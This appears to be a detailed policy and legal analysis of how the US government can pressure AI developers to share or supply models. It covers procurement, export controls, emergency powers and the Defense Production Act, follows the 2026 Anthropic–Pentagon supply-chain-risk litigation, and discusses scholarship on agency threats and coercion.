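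The main legal weakness is that both definitions are about sabotage, and a disagreement over terms isn't sabotage. Officials could reply that nobody can fully inspect a large model, so a supplier might have hidden something harmful inside. But that is true of every frontier model, so accepting this argument would let an agency exclude any AI company it chose.

A refusal to allow testing would give officials a somewhat better argument, since they would know less about that company's model than about its rivals'. But they would still have to explain why declining a non-binding test made sabotage more likely. The government would also weaken its case if it used these statutes alongside the DPA, because it would be claiming that the company's product is essential while also claiming that it is too dangerous to use.

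An interagency council created by the 2018 law can also recommend orders that exclude a supplier from purchases across the government or remove its products from federal systems. These orders exclude a supplier most completely, but they involve more officials and steps than one agency's decision.

### Export controls

Export controls can apply to a company that sells nothing to the government. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, lets the Commerce Department require a license before American technology goes abroad, on national security or foreign policy grounds. The department can write a general rule or, in some cases, notify one company by letter that a product now needs a license, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022.

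Export controls can also apply inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as sending it to that person's country. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a control on a model's weights could disrupt its developer's own work.

In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule on the worldwide spread of AI that put controls on the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule. The controls it placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 were much more forceful, and no other government power is known to have taken a released frontier model off the market.

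Officials cannot use export controls to force a company to share a model, but they can offer a license in exchange for cooperation. Their decisions are also harder to challenge than those of most agencies, because Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge an agency for acting arbitrarily or without public comment. A company could still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

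One such argument is that hosted access isn't an export. The Commerce Department has long held that foreign customers do not receive software merely by using it on an American server. A control on weights is therefore easier to defend legally than a control on foreigners' use of a chatbot. A developer could also argue that the government was restricting speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software, but it did not bar the government from regulating the code for security reasons.

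### Emergency economic powers

Once a president has declared a national emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets them block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The emergency has to concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 used IEEPA as well as the DPA. It told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. IEEPA suited this rule because the danger came from foreign customers. An American company's refusal to work with an American agency is a domestic dispute, so to use IEEPA the government would have to focus on something foreign about the company, such as its overseas customers or investors, or the risk that China would steal the model.

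Courts have recently been strict about IEEPA. The Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs in early 2026. The law also protects the exchange of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A chatbot's answers might also count as informational materials. The government could use emergency powers to do a lot of damage to a company with foreign business before a court ruled, but those powers are a poor basis for demanding access to a model.

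### Ordinary purchasing decisions

The government's simplest response to a refusal is to buy from someone else. No company has a right to a government contract, and agencies can move quickly. According to Venable, the General Services Administration announced on a Friday evening that it was removing Anthropic from USAi and from its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog from which agencies buy common products at agreed prices.

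Agencies can also put their demands into future contracts. Without a new law, they could refuse to buy any model that CAISI had not tested, which would make testing compulsory for companies that want federal customers. The GSA's proposed clause on "any lawful government purpose" would set terms of use in a similar way.

The threat to stop buying from a company depends on having other suppliers. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* noted during the February dispute that the Pentagon could turn to Google, OpenAI or xAI. When one company is well ahead, as Anthropic briefly was with Mythos, an agency that stops buying from that company hurts its own work. A developer with little government business also has less to lose.

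Formal debarment is harsher and slower. It bars a company from federal contracts, usually for up to three years, but the agency has to show a cause, such as fraud or seriously poor performance, and let the company respond. Declining a voluntary agreement would not normally qualify if the company was honest about it.

A company's best legal argument against an ordinary cancellation is that the government was punishing it for its speech. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect government contractors from losing their contracts because of what they say. The cancellation is almost impossible to challenge if the agency chooses a better or cheaper model and says nothing about the company's opinions. The company has much more evidence of retaliation if an official has posted about punishing it.

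### The prospect of a testing law

Congress could replace these improvised forms of pressure with a law directly requiring companies to share models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed one in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing program in the Energy Department and ban developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part. Officials could demand the model's code, training data and weights. A company that broke the rules would owe at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed the bill.

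More proposals followed in 2026, often tied to limits on state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

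Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would let the government block unsafe models and legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care). It too would override state laws. Supporters of regulation disagree about whether to accept that in exchange for federal rules. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits, but also asked that states keep the right to set stricter rules.

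Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by September 29, the day six companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election. Around the same time, a Republican objection stopped Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill from passing quickly, though the Senate could still pass it later. Two of his other bills passed, and Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that he would keep trying to pass the blocked one.

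Dario Amodei outlined his own legislation on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside the leading AI companies. The government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Officials would have power over a model before it was finished, which none of the testing agreements appears to give them. This is only a proposal, and Sacks has called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

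The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire. Sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, so a testing law is unlikely to help officials in a dispute this winter.

The table ranks the levers from fastest to slowest. "Legal risk" is the chance that a court would stop the government. The ratings are rough because courts have rarely applied these laws to AI.

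| Lever | Speed | Reach | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canceling or declining contracts | Days | Narrow: federal sales only | Low, unless officials reveal a wish to punish speech |
| Export controls | Days, if by letter | Wide: can disrupt sales and research, but cannot compel sharing | Low to medium; higher for hosted access |
| Emergency economic powers | Days after a declaration | Medium: transactions with a foreign interest | High in a domestic dispute |
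| DPA order for an existing product | Days to weeks | Medium: can compel delivery | Low for priority service; medium if it removes usage limits |
| Supply chain designation | Days if urgent, otherwise weeks | Medium: federal sales and some contractors' work | High if the real dispute is over terms |
| DPA information demand | Weeks to months | Narrow: reports and records | Low for a survey; medium for continuing safety reports |
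| DPA order for a retrained model | Months, including the training | Wide: could change the model itself | High |
| New testing law | Months to years | Wide: could cover every frontier developer | Low, if Congress writes it clearly |

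## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Between February 24 and March 5, 2026, officials threatened the company with the Defense Production Act, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and excluded it under both supply chain statutes. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions. A judge in California struck down most of the measures, while an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

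### From trusted supplier to ultimatum

Before the dispute, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a safe supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August it agreed with the General Services Administration to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons applied throughout this period. The Pentagon first identified the company as a possible supply chain risk on March 2, 2026.

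The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its whole workforce. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage limits and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

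From December 4, Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei wanted a limit on surveillance because he thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He wanted a limit on weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which mistakes could be so grave. Better models might remove his objection on weapons, but his objection on surveillance would remain until the law changed. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

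Both sides also argued in public. In a January 9 memorandum, Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. The same month, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democratic governments, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Press reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the publicity.

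On February 24 Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. The government has not disputed Heck's account of it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

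Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The penalties

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

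Other agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff received a message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use Claude on February 28. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its filter for dangerous nuclear questions, sent the company stop-work orders.

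The Pentagon prepared its formal justification after the announcement. On March 2, Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. He relied on two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The Pentagon notified Anthropic on March 4. On March 5, its chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

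But the negotiations had not ended. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic as a hostile company and an "unacceptable national security threat".

### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon had good reason to resist a supplier's veto over lawful missions. Michael said in a court declaration that at the December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, treated this as an offer to relax the limits. But an exception that required calling a company would be of little use to an officer in the middle of an operation.

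Michael also said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to another supplier. Lin found no evidence showing what the executive's concern was or that Anthropic had tried to stop Claude's use. Before the penalties, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The government's second argument was that, because nobody can fully inspect a model, Anthropic might secretly alter a future version to reflect its own moral and policy views. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), government lawyer Sharon Swingle describes a "very real prospect of new red lines" and an increasingly hostile posture in the negotiations. The Pentagon also argued that ordinary purchasing powers were inadequate for dealing with Anthropic as a subcontractor, which mattered in practice because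 the military had been using Claude through other companies' products.

These arguments are good reasons to choose another supplier but weaker evidence of sabotage. After dropping its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during combat, the government relied on the risk of tampering with new versions. The Pentagon's own tests could miss a well-hidden flaw, but the government presented no evidence that those tests were inadequate or that an audit of Claude had found tampering.

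The government's lawyers also cited an internal memo, published by The Information, in which Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying about them. An official might reasonably lose trust in a supplier after reading that, but the article was dated March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination. Lin found no sign that Hegseth had known about the memo when he signed.

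### Anthropic's case in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It challenged the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because only that court hears such challenges. It challenged everything else in the Northern District of California.

Anthropic mainly argued there that the government was punishing it for speaking. It said it had openly insisted on two contract terms that had been in force for years, and had offered to leave if the Pentagon did not want them. It also argued that officials had given it no chance to respond and had used a law on sabotage against a company that had done nothing in secret.

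On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party likely to win its case from harm that a later judgment could not repair. It stopped the agencies from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the Section 3252 designation. But it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

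Lin gave her final judgment on August 27. It went mostly in Anthropic's favor.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The government retaliated against Anthropic's speech (First Amendment) | Won |
| The government gave no notice or chance to respond (Fifth Amendment) | Won |
| Hegseth's contractor ban and the Section 3252 designation were unlawful and arbitrary (Administrative Procedure Act) | Won against Hegseth and the Pentagon |
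| Agencies imposed sanctions without legal authority (Administrative Procedure Act) | Won against nine agencies, including the Pentagon; lost against five whose actions were not shown to be final |
| Trump's order exceeded the president's powers | Lost |

The judgment also cleared several bodies, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, that Anthropic conceded had not taken part.

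On the speech claim, Lin first asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the penalties, and she found direct evidence of this in the officials' words. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", Hegseth had condemned its "rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in a hostile way "through the press". The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same penalties without Anthropic's statements.

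It argued that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without penalty, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Hegseth had also threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied the threat to the contract. This is the strongest evidence against Lin's conclusion. She answered that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, and that nobody there mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The government had also told the court that it feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties just by accepting the terms.

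That last inference is debatable, because Hegseth's ultimatum offered Anthropic a way out. But the extent of the penalties supports Lin. If the Pentagon objected only to a contract term, it could have stopped buying Claude. It didn't need to bar its contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, and the government had even less reason to stop civilian agencies from using the model.

The Fifth Amendment claim depended on whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Lin held that the company was entitled to notice because the government had both damaged its reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company, should have had notice and a chance to rebut the unclassified evidence. Notice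 could have made a difference for Anthropic, because its engineers could have explained that they had no access to Claude once the military had deployed it.

Lin also found that refusing contract terms did not make Anthropic an "adversary" under Section 3252. Congress enacted the law after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Lin warned that if stubborn bargaining could make a company an adversary, the statute would barely limit the secretary.

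The Pentagon had skipped required steps too. Michael, rather than an intelligence official, wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available but did not identify any that the Pentagon had considered. His six identical letters to congressional committees lacked the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. Given these failures, the rushed paperwork, and the government's changing explanations, Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

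The government eventually conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to contractors, but he never withdrew it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have enforced it without an announcement by not giving new work to companies that ignored it.

Anthropic lost its claim about presidential power because it had not shown that Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority for his order. The loss made little practical difference, since the company was still entitled to a permanent injunction against the agencies. Lin refused the government's request to delay that injunction for a week. The Pentagon could still choose other suppliers.

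### The Washington case

The D.C. Circuit gave Hegseth much more latitude, refusing on April 8 to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and agreed to hear the case quickly. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during the war with Iran, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

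This decision settled who should bear the risk during the case but left the main legal questions open. The Pentagon could keep excluding Claude under one law, while Lin's injunction protected Anthropic from the other measures.

At the hearing on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, focused on the technology. Katsas said the Pentagon could worry that Claude was unpredictable even if Anthropic had no way to switch it off. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both points also applied to the models the Pentagon was buying to replace Claude.

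Many outsiders filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Clearinghouse lists briefs from 149 former judges, former military service secretaries, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary. Rozenshtein, the law professor who analyzed the Defense Production Act threat, also filed one. The docket shows only one outside brief for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

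On September 25 the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within the statute and the Constitution. The decision depended largely on Section 4713's definition of supply chain risk, which covers someone who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that these words describe people with bad intentions. CCIA explains that the majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" to include skillfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to include merely declining to allow something. Anthropic could therefore be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does", whatever its reasons.

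Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the statute as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and warned that under the majority's view a supplier becomes a supply chain risk if it is able and willing to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, fears this makes ordinary license terms dangerous for contractors.

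The majority's reading also creates a problem for the Pentagon's preferred suppliers. OpenAI says it can update the safety software around its models on classified networks, while Anthropic had no such control over Claude Gov. If openly controlling a product counts as manipulating it, OpenAI is better able to do so than Anthropic was. The Pentagon has accepted OpenAI's terms, but a later secretary could find them unreasonable.

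Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's words pointed to other threats. The text of Section 4713 gives the majority some support because, unlike Section 3252, it does not require an adversary. The two courts could therefore reach different results without directly contradicting each other on the law. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malice, and Congress seems unlikely to have meant the last item to cover a supplier that openly enforces its contract.

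The courts also differed on urgency. The D.C. Circuit let Hegseth skip the usual notice period on national security grounds, although Anthropic had pointed out that he wanted the military to keep using Claude for up to six months. Officials could answer that removing Claude overnight during a war would have been dangerous. That explains the phase-out, but not why Anthropic couldn't have submitted a written response while it was under way.

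On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider their decision or the full court to rehear the case en banc. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argued that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required.

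The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and full appeals courts rarely grant these requests.

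### What the dispute cost

The best-known figure, $200 million, was the most Anthropic could have earned under the agreement. Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled the company's contracts after the March designation, but months later government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

Anthropic feared much larger losses among private customers. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model for non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration.

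Anthropic made the revenue estimates while seeking an injunction, and it assumed that every measure would stay in force. Lin's order blocked most of the measures within a month. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring and that its valuation rose, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her order. The estimates therefore show what Anthropic stood to lose. Its actual losses were probably much smaller, though they may still be substantial because the Pentagon's own exclusion was never suspended.

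Trade associations told the court that contractors among their members had lost contracts and might have to re-engineer products that included Claude. They said these companies had no clear guidance on what to do about work they had already done with it.

The court record contains no estimate of what the Pentagon spent on replacing Claude. The Pentagon had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but when that period ended on September 1, it had not yet moved all its classified work to other models. In the meantime, the military was relying on a product that its leaders had declared a security threat.

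### Who had leverage over whom

The government's greatest advantage was speed. Trump and Hegseth imposed their penalties in an afternoon, but Anthropic needed 27 days to get its first court order and never got one against the Section 4713 designation. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, the Pentagon had almost finished replacing Claude. Even if Anthropic wins a rehearing, a court can remove the designation but is unlikely to make the military buy from the company again.

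Yet Anthropic kept its two limits despite the pressure, so the Pentagon did not get Claude on the terms Hegseth had asked for. The Pentagon needed Claude for months after the ban, and Michael was still trying to make a deal when the designation arrived. The Pentagon could refuse a compromise largely because OpenAI and other competitors were available.

Anthropic's brief lead over its competitors gave it some leverage of its own. Within weeks, agencies were seeking access to Mythos for cybersecurity. Lin cited those talks as evidence that the government did not really see the company as a saboteur.

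One dispute is not enough to show how officials would treat other refusals. Anthropic was rich enough to fight in two courts, while a smaller developer might have given in or gone out of business before the first ruling. The dispute was also very public. The government says it would have made the same risk assessment if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin found otherwise. No comparable private refusal is known that could test either claim. The case also did not involve testing before release. A developer that declined to show a model to CAISI would not be limiting any military operation, so officials would need a different justification for punishing it.

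Courts also have not decided whether the Defense Production Act would have let Hegseth take Claude without Anthropic's limits. Lin did not have to decide that question, and she mentioned his threat to use the Act only because it was hard to reconcile with his claim that Anthropic endangered national security.

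## How does the threat of compulsion change what companies agree to?

Anthropic is the only frontier developer known to have fought the government's terms in court. Its competitors signed, but their signatures do not show whether they wanted the deal or feared the consequences of refusing. A successful threat leaves little evidence, because the company gives in and the official never has to act. Legal scholars studied this problem long before AI, in divorce settlements and in regulators' dealings with businesses.

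### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) argued that divorce law mainly gives couples a framework for settling their own affairs. Each spouse has some idea of what a judge would award, so neither has much reason to accept less. Mnookin's later article *Divorce Bargaining* points out that most couples never ask a court to decide a contested issue. The law therefore mostly affects people who stay out of court.

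Like a divorcing couple, an AI company negotiating with an agency has to think about what happens if the talks fail. The company will find that harder to predict, because judges have rarely applied the Defense Production Act or the supply chain statutes to AI. The government can also do more damage than a spouse could, for example by putting the company's products under export controls.

A simple model shows how this can affect the terms. Suppose an agency asks for a term that would cost the company C, counting delays, security risks and anything else the company dislikes about it. In return the company gets a deal worth B. If it refuses, it expects the government to punish it with probability p. The punishment would cost L, but the company would recover a share r of that loss in court. Refusing therefore costs p(1 − r)L on average, and the company does better by accepting if:

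C < B + p(1 − r)L

In an example with invented figures, a deal is worth $50 million to a company. The company sees a 10 percent chance of a punishment that would cost it $2 billion, and it expects to recover half of that loss. The threat then adds 0.10 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $100 million, so the company will accept a term that costs up to $150 million, three times its limit without the threat.

| Change to the invented example | Part due to the threat | Highest cost the company accepts |
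|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $150 million |
| Chance of punishment rises to 50% | $500 million | $550 million |
| Company expects to recover 90% in court | $20 million | $70 million |
| Loss would be only $200 million | $10 million | $60 million |

The company would accept a term that costs $30 million even without the threat. The threat changes its decision only on terms that cost between $50 million and $150 million, so an agreement can be voluntary in some of its terms and coerced in others.

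The Defense Production Act adds a different kind of pressure, because the government might get what it wants even if the company refuses. Suppose the company in the example thinks that if it refuses, there is a 25 percent chance officials will successfully order it to accept the term anyway, without the benefits of the deal. Refusing then saves only 75 percent of the term's cost on average, so the highest cost the company would accept rises from $150 million to $200 million ($150 million divided by 0.75).

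The p in the model is the company's own estimate, and officials can raise it without contacting the company. When Hegseth publicly punished Anthropic, every other developer had reason to reconsider what might follow a refusal. Punishing one company is also easier when others can replace it. If all the leading developers had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon could not have excluded them without giving up the best models. But each developer could win business by signing while the others held out, and competitors that agreed on terms in advance might face an antitrust suit.

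The model treats every cost as money, which fits Anthropic's refusal poorly. Amodei said the company could not accept the Pentagon's terms in good conscience. Either Anthropic valued its limits very highly, or it thought Hegseth was unlikely to carry out everything he had threatened, or both. The public record isn't enough to tell which.

### Why winning in court may not remove the pressure

Even a company that is sure to win in court can have something to fear, because a victory can return very little of what it lost. In the model, r measures how much of its loss the company gets back. The Administrative Procedure Act, one of the laws under which Anthropic won in California, lets judges cancel an agency's action but does not provide money damages. A customer that switched to a competitor while the case was pending does not have to come back.

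A company that wins one case can also lose another. After Anthropic's August victory, the law firm Jones Walker pointed out in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) that the ruling left another designation standing. The appeals court in Washington upheld that designation in September. Lawyers at Blank Rome then suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Although the decision concerned Claude's use in the Pentagon's information systems, a cautious contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to keep its military work separate, even without an official request.

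Even if a company won its legal case completely, the government could buy from its competitors instead, and the company would still need the government's cooperation on export licenses, security clearances and future contracts.

A company that gives in early may never get the chance to challenge the agency in court. Judges generally review only an agency's final decisions, and a warning in a meeting is usually not one. If the company complies after the warning, the agency has no need to make a final decision.

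The Washington ruling may have strengthened the government's position with companies outside the case. If the ruling led the company in the invented example to expect to recover 25 percent of its loss instead of 50, the highest cost it would accept would rise from $150 million to $200 million without any new threat. But a company can also overestimate L. Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, after a judge had blocked most of the measures against it.

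### Are informal threats ever good policy?

*Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) defends the use of threats in place of rules when an industry is changing quickly, a practice most legal scholars dislike. An agency that makes a binding rule too early may put a mistake into law for years, while one that waits may find that companies have already set the industry's norms without public input. A threat lets officials influence the industry while they learn about it. Wu thinks threats are much harder to justify in settled industries, where officials can find out the facts before making rules.

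Wu counts warning letters, speeches and private meetings as threats if they warn of possible action against what a company is doing or plans to do. One of his examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told internet providers to respect four freedoms of their users, including the freedom to use the applications they chose. The commission later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. In less than a month, Madison River agreed to stop and to pay $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing.

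Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replies that Wu offers a false choice between threatening and doing nothing. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or use emergency rulemaking. Brito adds that officials who know too little to write a good rule can't make a good threat either, and that if a threat changes what companies do, its mistakes do harm. Wu says an agency can usually withdraw a threat that turns out to be unnecessary, but Brito finds no evidence for this and expects officials to protect their reputations instead. Hegseth never withdrew his order to contractors, even after the government's lawyers stopped defending its legal basis, which supports Brito's view.

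Another of Brito's examples resembles the Anthropic dispute. The Food and Drug Administration sends companies warning letters about supposed violations, and has sometimes advised government buyers not to deal with a company until it resolves the matter. The government buys so many prescription drugs that the company often has little choice but to comply. If the company sued, the agency would argue that the dispute was not ready for a court to decide. A small company may not survive long enough to test a threat in court. In Brito's main case study, he says threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission drove the maker of Buckyballs, a magnetic desk toy, out of business.

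Wu's argument fits pre-release testing better than it fits the Pentagon's contract terms. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, officials did not know how soon other companies would have similar models, and a detailed rule written that month would probably have become outdated. By contrast, the Pentagon knew what it wanted from Anthropic. The two disagreed about who should decide how the military uses a model, and waiting for more information would not have resolved that.

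Wu, the best-known defender of agency threats, also accepts limits on them. According to Brito, he considers threats presumptively abusive if officials use them to get around explicit limits that Congress has set. Judge Lin found that Hegseth had skipped steps required by the law he was threatening to use, so on her findings his threat was presumptively abusive by Wu's standard.

### When does persuasion become unlawful coercion?

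Officials may criticize companies, ask for their help and appeal to their patriotism. The First Amendment limits this informal pressure when officials use it to suppress speech. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), which concerned a Rhode Island commission that tried to keep "objectionable" books from young people.

The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. It sent notices to distributors, thanking them in advance for their cooperation and reminding them that it could recommend prosecution. Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesaler, received at least 35. After each one, it stopped filling orders and collected unsold copies from shops, and a police officer usually visited to ask what it had done. Rhode Island argued that Silverstein had been free to ignore the notices. The Supreme Court held that Silverstein's compliance was not voluntary,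 because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

The publishers brought that case. The Court noted that a distributor who loses a few titles is unlikely to lose enough money to justify suing, while a publisher has much more at stake. The contractors who dropped Claude are in a similar position to the distributor because they can buy another model, so Anthropic had to sue.

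In 2024 the Court applied the same principle to Maria Vullo, New York's former financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, accused Vullo of pressing insurers and other companies she regulated to cut ties with it. All nine justices held that the NRA had plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* explains that officials cannot get around constitutional limits by acting indirectly.

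Courts deciding whether an official has coerced a company consider the official's tone, their power over the company, whether the company saw the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The Congressional Research Service adds that a threat of future regulation can count as coercion. Every factor would weigh strongly toward finding Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic coercive. A polite request to show the NSA a model first would be much harder to classify, especially if it came from an office that also influences export licenses.

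*Vullo* has limits as a precedent. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) points out that the Court assumed the NRA's allegations were true because it was reviewing a dismissal. In 2025 an appeals court granted Vullo immunity, ruling that the law had not been clear enough when she acted. This ended the First Amendment claim against her, and the NRA recovered nothing from her despite its win in the Supreme Court.

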